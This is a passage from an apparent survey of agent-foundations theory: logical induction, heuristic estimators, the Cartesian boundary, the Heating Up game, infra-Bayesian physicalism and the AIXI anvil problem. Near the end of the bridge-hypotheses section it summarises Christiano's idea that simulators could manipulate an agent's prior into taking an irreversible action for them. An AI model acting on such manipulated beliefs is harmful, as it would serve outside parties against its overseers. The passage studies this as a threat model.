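Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any single input n proves the statement φ<sub>n</sub>, "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". For illustration, suppose the reasoner always prices φ<sub>n</sub> at 0.60 on day n, and the deductive process proves φ<sub>n</sub> on day 3n. A trader buys one share in φ<sub>n</sub> on day n, waits for its proof, and then buys a share in φ<sub>3n</sub>.

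| Day | Shares certain to pay | Bought today | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | φ<sub>1</sub> | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | φ<sub>1</sub> | φ<sub>3</sub> | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> | φ<sub>9</sub> | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 27 | φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, φ<sub>9</sub> | φ<sub>27</sub> | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

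Every proof adds 0.40 to the trader's net worth, which never falls below −0.60 and grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits these prices, so they cannot come from a logical inductor. The same strategy works if the prices keep falling short of 1 by any fixed amount. For example, if the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n kept dropping below 0.99, a trader could earn at least 0.01 each time, again without limit. In a logical inductor, these prices must therefore converge to 1.

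The argument works however slowly the proofs arrive. If the proof of φ<sub>n</sub> arrived on day 10<sup>n</sup>, the trader would buy on day 1, day 10, and then not again until day 10<sup>10</sup>. Its profit would still grow without limit, but the reasoner could misprice the statements for an extremely long time before losing much.

A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 0.90 breaks the rule against jumps. An acceptable version might buy a full share at 0.85 or less, half a share at 0.875, and nothing at 0.90 or more.

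### How this differs from a ban on all Dutch books

A reasoner who pays what looks like a fair price for a bet on the wrong digit of pi violates the classical ban on Dutch books, because the bet is certain to lose. The logical induction criterion allows such losses as long as no efficient trader can turn them into unlimited profit, so a reasoner can meet it without knowing the digit.

In another respect the criterion is stricter, because a trader can count as exploiting a reasoner's prices without a guaranteed profit, whereas a Dutch book has to win in every possible world. Suppose the axioms do not refute φ, yet its price sinks towards 0. A trader that starts with 1 can spend 0.50 on a share when the price is below 1/2, 0.25 on another when it is below 1/4, and so on. It can never lose more than 1, but in the worlds where φ is true each share is worth 1, so the total value of its shares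 grows without limit. This counts as exploitation, so the price of φ must stay above some positive number in the limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but don't prove either φ or ψ alone. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 pays 5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

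### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm must set prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit, even though their trades depend on those prices. It first combines the traders into a single trader, then searches for prices at which that trader cannot gain.

The algorithm lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial. Each day it runs a pair's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list, but only the first n entries can trade on day n.

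Some traders on the list could lose without limit, so for every trader and every whole number b, the algorithm makes a version that can lose at most b. Before each trade, the algorithm checks what the version's holdings would be worth in every plausible world and shrinks the trade if it might break the cap. A version that has already lost b stops trading. The market still faces every trader that can exploit its prices, because such a trader has limited losses and some cap is high enough never to affect it.

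The algorithm then adds all the versions together, with a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup> for the k-th trader with a cap of b. The combined trader's total losses can never exceed

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} b\cdot 2^{-k-b}=2.$$

If any single trader made unlimited profits, its fixed share of the total would eventually outweigh these losses, so the combined trader would exploit the prices too. The sum over b has infinitely many terms, but a program can still calculate each day's trade, because caps above a certain size cannot have had any effect yet, so the versions with those caps all make the same trade.

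The remaining step is to find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Suppose it trades in only one sentence, and at a price of p it buys 0.7 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. It would buy 0.2 shares at a price of 0.5, sell 0.2 at 0.9, and do nothing at 0.7. To find such a price in general, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds the number of shares bought to the price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the adjustment leaves a price unchanged, the trader is either not trading, buying at a price of 1, or selling at a price of 0, and it cannot profit in any of these cases.

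With many sentences, the trade in one can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself maps at least one point to itself, so the adjustment always leaves some list of prices unchanged. The theorem requires continuity, so each trader's trades must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 0.5 and sold otherwise would leave the algorithm with no suitable price.

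An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so on day n the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader would gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> in any world. Over all days these gains add up to at most 1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader within it exploits the prices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a fixed point, to prove that an oracle's answers about a predictor can match what the predictor computes when it consults that same oracle.

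### What a logical inductor's probabilities are like

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, that its probabilities are computable and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that versions of ten others follow from the logical induction criterion. Deriving so many properties from one requirement is good evidence that it captures something about reasoning, although several hold only in weakened forms.

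If the axioms are consistent, the price of every sentence converges. The trolled agent in Demski's argument could swing between probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 forever. A trader who bought at 0.20 and sold at 0.80 would earn 0.60 from every swing, so a logical inductor cannot swing this way forever. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. No program can compute these limits in general, but they are limit computable because the algorithm's prices approach them.

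Convergence also connects logical induction to Solomonoff's theory. One can add symbols to the language for unknown bits that the axioms don't mention. The limiting prices then give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's M. Unlike M, they also give a positive probability to the axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true together.

**Patterns in what is provable.** If a polynomial-time program can write down a series of statements that the axioms all prove, the price of the n-th statement on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones. The reasoner can also respect logical relations between statements without knowing which are true. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or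 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n add up to nearly 1 on day n, once n is large enough.

If a series of statements has no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the reasoner assigns each statement a probability close to the fraction of statements in the series that are true. For example, it gives a probability close to 10% that an extremely distant digit of pi is a 7, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition.

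**Calibration.** Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm generates a sequence of statements, each of which the axioms prove or disprove, and the reasoner assigns probabilities near 0.80 to infinitely many of them. If the share of true statements among those given probabilities near 0.80 converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to about 80%.

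The exception matters because a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each group are all true or all false depending on whether a very distant digit of pi, different for each group, is even. The right probability for each statement is 50%. But each finished group makes up just over 90% of all the statements so far, so the share of true statements swings between more than 90% and less than 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where an efficient program can work out how the earlier statements turned out before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one. In those cases, the reasoner's average error converges to zero.

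**Beliefs about its own beliefs.** Sentences about programs can describe the inductor's own prices. For a polynomial-time sequence of claims such as "the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", the inductor eventually assigns probability near 1 to the true claims and near 0 to the false ones, except when the price is too close to 0.6 or 0.7 to tell.

A sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8" could still cause trouble because it refers to its own price. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, while if the price were clearly above 0.8, it would be false and they would sell. With one such sentence for each day, the price converges to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. The reasoner also comes to expect no predictable change in its own prices, in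 the sense that its price on day n for the n-th statement in a series approaches the price it expects to give that statement on a chosen later day.

### What the theorems leave out

The guarantees concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so it could set every price to 0 on day 23. Its early probabilities can be badly incoherent. On day 17 it might give 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ, which would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional probabilities at 1.

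Running the algorithm would take an enormous amount of time. If a day's trades involve 100 sentences, there can be about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of truth values to check for a single list of prices. With only ten candidate prices per sentence, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> lists to search. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)".

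A logical inductor never becomes certain of some true generalisations. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over consistent axioms comes to believe that the axioms have no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols. But it never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length, because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Gaifman wanted a reasoner's belief in a generalisation to approach certainty as the reasoner checks every instance. The result by Sawin and Demski implies that no computable approximation can combine this with limiting beliefs that are coherent and non-dogmatic, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman's requirement. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, a 2026 paper, also covers limitative results for computable inductive logics.

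A logical inductor also does not choose actions, including which questions to think about. It could supply the 10% probability in the bet on a digit of pi, but something else would have to decide whether computing the digit is worthwhile. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction alongside programs that cooperate only if they can prove a certain statement within a time limit. Until they find a proof, these programs treat a nearly certain statement the same as a hopeless one. Logical induction offers a way to tell the two apart, but how an agent should act on the probabilities is a further problem.

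### Whether the unbounded assumption has gone

Logical induction removes the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. The reasoner computes each day's probabilities in finite time, and the theorems describe how these probabilities improve. But logical induction assumes that the reasoner has unlimited days and more computing power than any trader whose profits it has to limit.

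A logical inductor must have a computational advantage over the traders if the language can describe programs. If its prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could work out in advance the price of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". If the price was below 0.5, the sentence would be true and the trader would buy a share. Otherwise the sentence would be false and the trader would sell one. The ban on jumps would not prevent this, because the order would be a fixed number computed beforehand. Each trade would gain at least 0.5, and by waiting for a proof before making the next one, the trader would never have more than 0.5 at risk. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, so no logical inductor can run in polynomial time.

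AIXItl, too, needs far more computing time than the programs it competes with. In both cases, a finite reasoner does well compared with weaker programs, but the best use of a fixed amount of computing power remains unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders, such as a running time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>, would give faster but less capable inductors. These inductors would still need more computing time than their traders. The proof relies on this advantage, which a reasoner would not have in a world with equally powerful rivals.

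### Estimating from arguments instead of track records

A logical inductor can assign a high probability to a statement because similar ones turned out to be true, without any reason why that particular statement should hold. Mathematicians often have such reasons long before they have a proof. In 1971, for example, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, which nobody proved until the 1990s. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask whether a program could evaluate such arguments.

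Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one x in 85, which suggests roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. For all numbers up to N, the same reasoning gives about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs. This count grows without limit as N increases, so the conjecture is probably true. The estimate uses the presumption of independence, which treats the expected value of XY as the expected value of X times that of Y when no connection between X and Y is known.

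The same rule predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The rule treats each number's primality as independent of the others, and its probability of 1 doesn't allow for someone noticing a connection between them. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%, and nobody has ruled out others that would change the estimate completely.

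Christiano and colleagues look for a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. They want it to return the right value for constants, make the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates, and stay consistent with proofs. It should also ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer whatever order the arguments come in, and treat quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection. They know of no estimator with all six properties.

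A simple estimator that accepts only proved bounds and guesses the midpoint between them can fail the requirements. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. But the midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each, for a total of 2. Assuming that A and B are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 would give 1/4 for each.

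The algorithm for logical induction has proven properties but is far too slow to use. The goal of heuristic estimation is an efficient program, which nobody has found. Such an estimator would only evaluate the arguments it is given, so someone else would have to find them. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, so a biased selection of arguments could mislead even a good estimator.

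*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property, because they eventually cannot predict changes in their own prices. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) seeks a single framework for a very large class of arguments, rather than a separate heuristic for each kind of problem.

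ARC's interest in the subject comes from AI. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu discussed the hope that formal heuristic arguments would define a "mechanistic anomaly", a case where a model produces its output by an unusual mechanism. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies a related idea, mechanistic estimation, to simple layered neural networks (MLPs) with random weights. The aim is to estimate a network's average output from its structure instead of running the network on many random inputs. It is still not known whether such methods can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the estimate must be very precise. Trained networks are harder still, because estimating their output would probably require information about how training produced the weights.

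## The Cartesian boundary between agent and environment

Logical induction relaxes logical omniscience but leaves in place another of AIXI's assumptions, that the agent stands outside the world it learns about. Alignment researchers call the dividing line the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that act on each other. They call models that assume it dualistic. The boundary combines three assumptions:

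- The agent and the environment exchange information only through percepts and actions.
- Nothing in the environment changes how the agent computes.
- The agent's computing has no side effects in the environment.

On a strict reading, a ban on all other traffic would already rule out tampering and side effects. Listing them separately is still useful because each can occur without the other. An opponent who has read the agent's source code has information that the agent's actions did not reveal, even if nobody has altered the agent and its computer has no side effects. A drug that wipes someone's memory changes how they think without going through their senses. A processor's heat warms the room regardless of what appears on the screen.

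AIXI's formula contains all three assumptions. An environment ν enters the formula only as ν(e ‖ a), the probability of percepts e given actions a, so the environment can respond only to actions and send back only percepts.

AIXI's formula takes a max over actions in every later cycle, which assumes that the agent will always pick the best available action, whatever percepts arrive. No percepts can replace a later max with a worse rule, so the formula cannot describe a future in which someone has rewired the agent.

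The formula has no term for time, memory or energy, so it treats the agent's computation as having no side effects. The environment does not change until it receives the agent's next action. Two programs that send the same actions therefore face the same probabilities, even if one looks up its answers in a table and the other searches for a century.

### The boundary and omniscience are independent

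AIXI has both a Cartesian boundary and logical omniscience, but a model can have either one alone. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a model with only the boundary, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can run programs on a computer, and it may not know what a program will output until it runs it. One action might be "run program 12", and the next percept would contain the output. Such an agent can decide whether to compute a digit of pi, which a logically omniscient agent cannot. The Cartesian boundary remains because the computer is part of the environment, and the agent interacts with it only through actions and percepts.

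The opposite case is a robot with a built-in oracle that instantly answers any mathematical question. The robot is logically omniscient, but its circuits still warm the room and someone can still unplug it. Knowing every consequence of its hypotheses won't help if none of them describes a robot that someone can unplug. Progress on logical uncertainty therefore doesn't remove the boundary. Kosoy also told Filan that she doesn't think removing the boundary helps us understand logical uncertainty.

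### The Heating Up game

Soares devised a small game to show what the boundary leaves out. An agent faces a box containing ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute and takes a great deal of computation to reverse. The box also has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent therefore gets 0 if it overheats, and otherwise 1 for P and 10 for X.

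Four agents show the difficulty.

| What the agent does | Action sent | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize at once | P | low | 1 |
| Searches for the key, gives up and takes one prize | P | high | 0 |
| Searches for the key and finds it | X | high | 0 |
| Already has the key in memory | X | low | 10 |

An environment that takes only actions as input must treat both agents that send P alike, and both agents that send X alike. The Heating Up game gives different rewards to agents that send the same action, so no such environment can be that game. Adding randomness doesn't help, because an environment that gave a reward of 1 for P half the time would do so at the same rate for both agents that send P. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence sums only over environments of this kind, so it never tests an agent on such a problem.

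An environment of this kind can still reproduce what happens to one particular agent. AIXItl does a similar, enormous amount of computing in every cycle, whichever action it sends. If this overheats the box, AIXItl gets a reward of 0 every time, and the hypothesis "every action gives a reward of 0" predicts its rewards perfectly. AIXItl cannot represent that it could have received more reward by computing less.

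When Soares announced his paper online in 2015, a reader suggested giving the computer sensors for its own heat. The agent would receive the readings as percepts and could learn from experience which actions go with heat. But the temperature depends on how much the agent has computed, which can't be determined from its actions. The two agents that send P would get different readings, so an environment that takes only actions as input can't produce the right readings, just as it can't produce the right rewards. If the agent had always searched for a key before sending X, it might still learn that X comes with heat, and it would then wrongly expect to overheat even after someone had told it the key.

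Soares replied that an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure might succeed in a version of the game with a heat channel, but that the score is no reason to expect this. The results in favor of such agents assume a boundary between agent and environment that does not hold in the game. He was less concerned with this game than with the lack of any measure for problems in which an agent's physical form matters.

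Another repair is to add an action that sets how much to compute, such as "search for a million steps". The heat can then be calculated from the action the environment receives, so the game becomes an ordinary problem for AIXI. Turing reinforcement learning similarly puts the heavy computing on a machine outside the agent. This works well if choosing how long to search takes little computing. But the agent makes that choice on its own side of the boundary, where the model ignores the effects of computing. AIXItl's deliberation could easily take far more computing than the search, in which case the extra action would account for hardly any of the heat.

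### Naturalized induction

A designer who repairs the model one channel at a time has to foresee every way an agent and its world can affect each other. Researchers at MIRI looked for a general solution instead, and named the problem naturalized induction. Rob Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines it as the problem of building an algorithm that predicts accurately while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in.

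Solomonoff's version of induction specifies a set of environments, a way to score predictions and a prior. Soares asks what should replace each when the environment contains and computes the agent.

Soares thinks it would be strange to score an algorithm on all computable environments, because almost none of them contain it. It would be natural to use only those that do, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for an environment to contain an algorithm. For example, a program that prints every whole number in turn will eventually print a number that encodes a complete record of any given finite computation, but few people would say that the program contains every agent that eventually stops running.

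The set must also include the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian. Soares argues that a definition of ideal learning shouldn't depend on today's physics being right.

An agent inside the world is harder to score than Solomonoff's predictor, which can't affect what it predicts and so is scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Such an agent could improve its forecasts by sitting in a dark room, where nothing happens. It could also build new sensors, which would give it more to predict and perhaps lead to more mistakes. Soares points out that a scoring rule must specify how to treat both behaviours. The rule must also allow for an environment that alters the agent's internals, and for a boundary between agent and environment that moves over time.

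The prior should still favour simple worlds. For programs, simplicity can mean length in bits, but it is less clear what it should mean for a set of possible realities, particularly one that includes physics nobody has thought of yet.

Solomonoff induction can't simply be applied to an agent inside its environment, because it relies on being larger than that environment. Even a cut-down version such as AIXItl leaves its own world out of its hypotheses. Soares expects the ideal answers to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable. He wants to use them to judge practical programs, just as Solomonoff's theory is used to judge predictors that stand outside what they predict. They might also explain how an agent's existence should affect its beliefs.

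A model of an agent that acts must also specify which actions the agent could have taken. In Hutter's set-up, the output channel defines these actions, and AIXI can feed each one to a hypothesis to predict what follows. In the Heating Up game, someone first has to find the agent inside its world and then decide what it could have done. The hardware determines whether any program could find the key without overheating.

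### Bridge hypotheses

One subproblem on Bensinger's list concerns bridge hypotheses, which link an agent's internal representations to physical things. AIXI has one fixed bridge, because it perceives whatever symbol is on its input tape. An agent with bridge hypotheses would treat this link as something to learn about.

Suppose a robot registers red whenever the voltage on wire 7 is above 3 volts. Its physical hypothesis describes wires, voltages and the objects around it, while its bridge hypothesis connects the voltage on wire 7 to seeing red. With both, the robot can work out that it will stop seeing red if someone cuts wire 7, even though the red objects are still there, and that its perceptions will end if something crushes the whole circuit. Similar hypotheses could link its memories and goals to other parts of its hardware, letting it foresee how damage to those parts would change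 its later behaviour. Its programmers wouldn't need to list these dangers in advance.

This describes what a solution should do but gives no algorithm. The robot also needs a prior that makes "red is a voltage on wire 7" more plausible than "red is the position of a dust grain on Mars". Bensinger lists finding such a prior as an open problem.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that a bridge probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. The laws may be short, but they don't specify what a particular camera will record. A Cartesian agent that uses them also needs a bridge, a rule that locates the camera in the universe and translates the state of the universe into pixels. This extra length gives the true hypothesis a very low initial weight under a simplicity prior, even though the reason for such a prior was that the world follows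 simple laws.

One defense of Solomonoff induction is that n extra bits in the true hypothesis add at most n bits to the total surprise of its predictions, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel answer that the extra bits can do far more harm when an agent has to act than when it only predicts. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of n binary digits, and learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. Describing the password takes n bits, but finding it can take 2<sup>n</sup> tries, or about a billion for a password of 30 digits.

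They also think that bridges that take many bits to describe lead to bad inferences. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics continues, and another is that a constant of nature changes once all the pixels are black. A Cartesian agent can describe this exception in very few bits, because "all pixels black" is a simple pattern in its percepts. If the exception adds ten bits, the strange hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the normal one, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. A physicist would give the strange hypothesis far less weight, because describing the exception in physical terms requires picking out one camera among all the objects in the universe.

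In the interview with Filan, Kosoy adds a stranger example, which she credits to Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simpler laws could simulate the agent's percepts and write them somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of particles. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" would then need a much shorter bridge than the true hypothesis. If it were 100 bits shorter overall, the prior would make it 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times as likely. The simulators could match the real world until a chosen moment and then make the agent expect a disaster unless it did something irreversible for them. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The attack works only if the agent can predict in some detail what such beings would want.

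### Space-time embedded intelligence

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring propose a more radical change. They treat the agent as something the environment computes and ask which program its designers should start running.

Their approach can express the Heating Up game. Suppose the designers can install one of three programs. They believe that a program that takes one prize always stays cool, that a brute-force search for the key always overheats, and that a cleverer search stays cool 30% of the time and finds the key whenever it does. The expected rewards are 1, 0 and 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the designers should install the cleverer search.

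But the calculation was easy only because the designers already knew how each program would behave on this hardware. Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's description requires a probability distribution that already captures the designers' beliefs about the environment, so it does little to explain how to arrive at those beliefs. Because the framework assumes almost nothing about the world, it can cover any case but gives little guidance in a particular one. The missing distribution contains the confusing part of the problem, as Yudkowsky's residual terms do.

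Soares responded similarly to another reader of his announcement, who suggested running a version of AIXI without actions on a machine whose operation has side effects. The reader expected this AIXI to recognise itself in its hypotheses and choose the side effects that lead to the most reward. Soares replied that AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff inductor, which would update on each observation and then do nothing. He agreed that studying programs on such a machine was a reasonable approach, and noted that it was very close to Orseau and Ring's. He thought the big question was still which distribution over environments to use. Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring's solution had problems and was never widely adopted.

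### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel try to do without bridge rules. They describe the world from no particular point of view, and the agent then looks for places in that world where its own program is running.

Their starting point is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole environment, which is always true of an agent smaller than its world. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for that option. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 60% of the time, it values a ticket that pays 1 on heads at 0.30 and a ticket that pays 1 on tails at 0.40.

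Knightian uncertainty is economists' term for uncertainty that no single probability captures. Representing it is useful when an agent understands only part of what it sees. Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits in which every second bit follows a simple pattern, and it has no idea about the others. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the other bits, and if these are badly wrong, it may fail to learn even the simple pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave those probabilities unspecified.

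A physicalist hypothesis, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the output of every program. Each hypothesis describes the physical state in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. The physical state and the programs' outputs are connected. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on the answer to the sum.

The main construction is the bridge transform, which uses such a hypothesis to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

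Suppose one program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen is dark or bright. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it believes the following about the screen.

| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shared by both | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two rows have a total weight of 0.3 in common. This part of the screen's behaviour could be the same whatever the program outputs, so it is no evidence that anything is running the program. The remaining 0.7 depends on the output. The bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. In general, this lower limit is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

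$$d_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|\phi_0(x)-\phi_1(x)\big|=\tfrac12\,(0.7+0.7)=0.7$$

Here φ<sub>0</sub> and φ<sub>1</sub> are the distributions over physical states x for the two outputs.

To handle many programs at once, Kosoy and Appel use triples (y, α, x), where y gives an output for every program, x is a physical state, and α is a set of lists of outputs, including y, that the physical facts leave open. The transform accepts a distribution over triples if it passes a test for every function s that turns one list of outputs into another. The test replaces y with s(y), discards the triples in which s(y) falls outside α, and drops α from the rest. The distribution passes if the original hypothesis allows the result.

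In the example, suppose the output is 0 and the physical facts leave both outputs open with a weight of 0.3, with 0.2 on a dark screen and 0.1 on a bright one. If s changes 0 to 1, exactly this weight remains. The hypothesis allows this because an output of 1 gives at least 0.2 to dark and at least 0.1 to bright. More than 0.2 on dark would fail the test, and more than 0.1 on bright would exceed what an output of 0 allows.

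The construction depends on Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities, the transform would classify more or less every program as always running. For example, if the output of 2 + 2 is already certain, no physical fact could count against the claim that the universe is computing 2 + 2.

**How the agent finds itself.** The agent knows its own source code, which takes a history of percepts and actions and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares two versions of the hypothesized world. In one, its code returns "raise the left hand" when given "red room" as input, and in the other it returns "raise the right hand". If the two versions differ, the hypothesized world is running the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

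This removes the need for a rule that picks out one camera. The towel also stops being a problem, because a hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes dark now has to refer to the agent's own program, which makes the hypothesis longer by about the length of the agent's source code. Hypotheses may also describe universes in which nothing runs the agent's code, so the agent can favour a theory such as evolution for explaining why the agent exists. A Cartesian agent can't do this, because it assumes its own existence.

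Kosoy and Appel also check their theory against the Cartesian one. If the world has a Cartesian boundary and never simulates the agent in situations that don't occur, the two theories give each policy the same value.

The theory could probably express the Heating Up game. The number of steps the agent's code takes is the output of another program, and a hypothesis can link the temperature to that number. But the agent chooses among possible outputs of its code, not among different ways of computing them, so it isn't obvious how the agent would learn to think less.

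The most disputed consequence is the monotonicity principle, Kosoy and Appel's conclusion that such an agent can only prefer more programs to run, or be indifferent. The agent's preferences are about which programs run and what they output. In the screen example, the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 0.7, but it has no upper bound below 1, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal that the program is running somewhere. An agent that judges options by the worst case and wants a program not to run must therefore assume that the program is running whatever the agent does, so this preference can't guide any choice.

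If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both its best. More generally, destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and for a selfish agent no life can be worse than death. Adding a separate world can never make things worse, even if that world contains only suffering.

Most people can imagine a life or a world that they would think worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly from most to least plausible in their view:

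- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so a theory of human preferences would need something extra.
- The formalism may be wrong. They know a cheap way to avoid the principle, but it spoils the way the theory handles more detailed descriptions of the world, and they expect it to damage learning.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some weight to what comes after it.
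- People should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also suggest that an AI with such preferences might do little harm in practice. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, but by then something else would already have gone badly wrong. They add that this needs more careful analysis.

Because the agent cares only about computations, it also can't value a real tree above a perfect simulation of one. Nor does it care how many copies of itself have exactly the same history. Kosoy defends this indifference by asking how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no principled way to count them.

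Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI couldn't easily learn the physicalist view from experience, even though its prior includes every computable hypothesis, because the view has to refer to the agent's own source code and AIXI has no finite source code. A computable agent's code is finite, but they argue that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent must have long code, so the physicalist view would start with a very low weight. Kosoy later told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might get round this by running a short version of itself there. Designers might then not need to build physicalism in, although she thinks they would still need the theory to understand what the agent had come to believe.

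The published theory covers only finite sets of states and a fixed time limit, and Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet proved that their agents learn well. In a review about a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on the open problems but had found no new ones. She called the monotonicity principle the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. However, later notes in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* report that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle, and that the theory can be extended to quantum physics.

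## The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

Yudkowsky claims that AIXI, if built, would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. The earliest statement of this claim that later writers quote is a comment he left on the blog Overcoming Bias, before his writing moved to the forum LessWrong in 2009. He was replying to someone who had said that people could build a working AI from AIXItl, given enough computing time. He replied that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually test some hypothesis under which the anvil brings a reward, because neither can represent an outside event changing how it computes.

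No ordinary computer can run AIXI, so the thought experiment gives it an impossible chip, inside a robot with a camera, arms and a receiver for rewards. The argument has four steps:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and gives probabilities for percepts.
2. No such program can describe an event that changes how AIXI turns percepts into actions.
3. AIXI therefore cannot expect the destruction of its own computation.
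4. AIXI therefore will not reliably avoid it.

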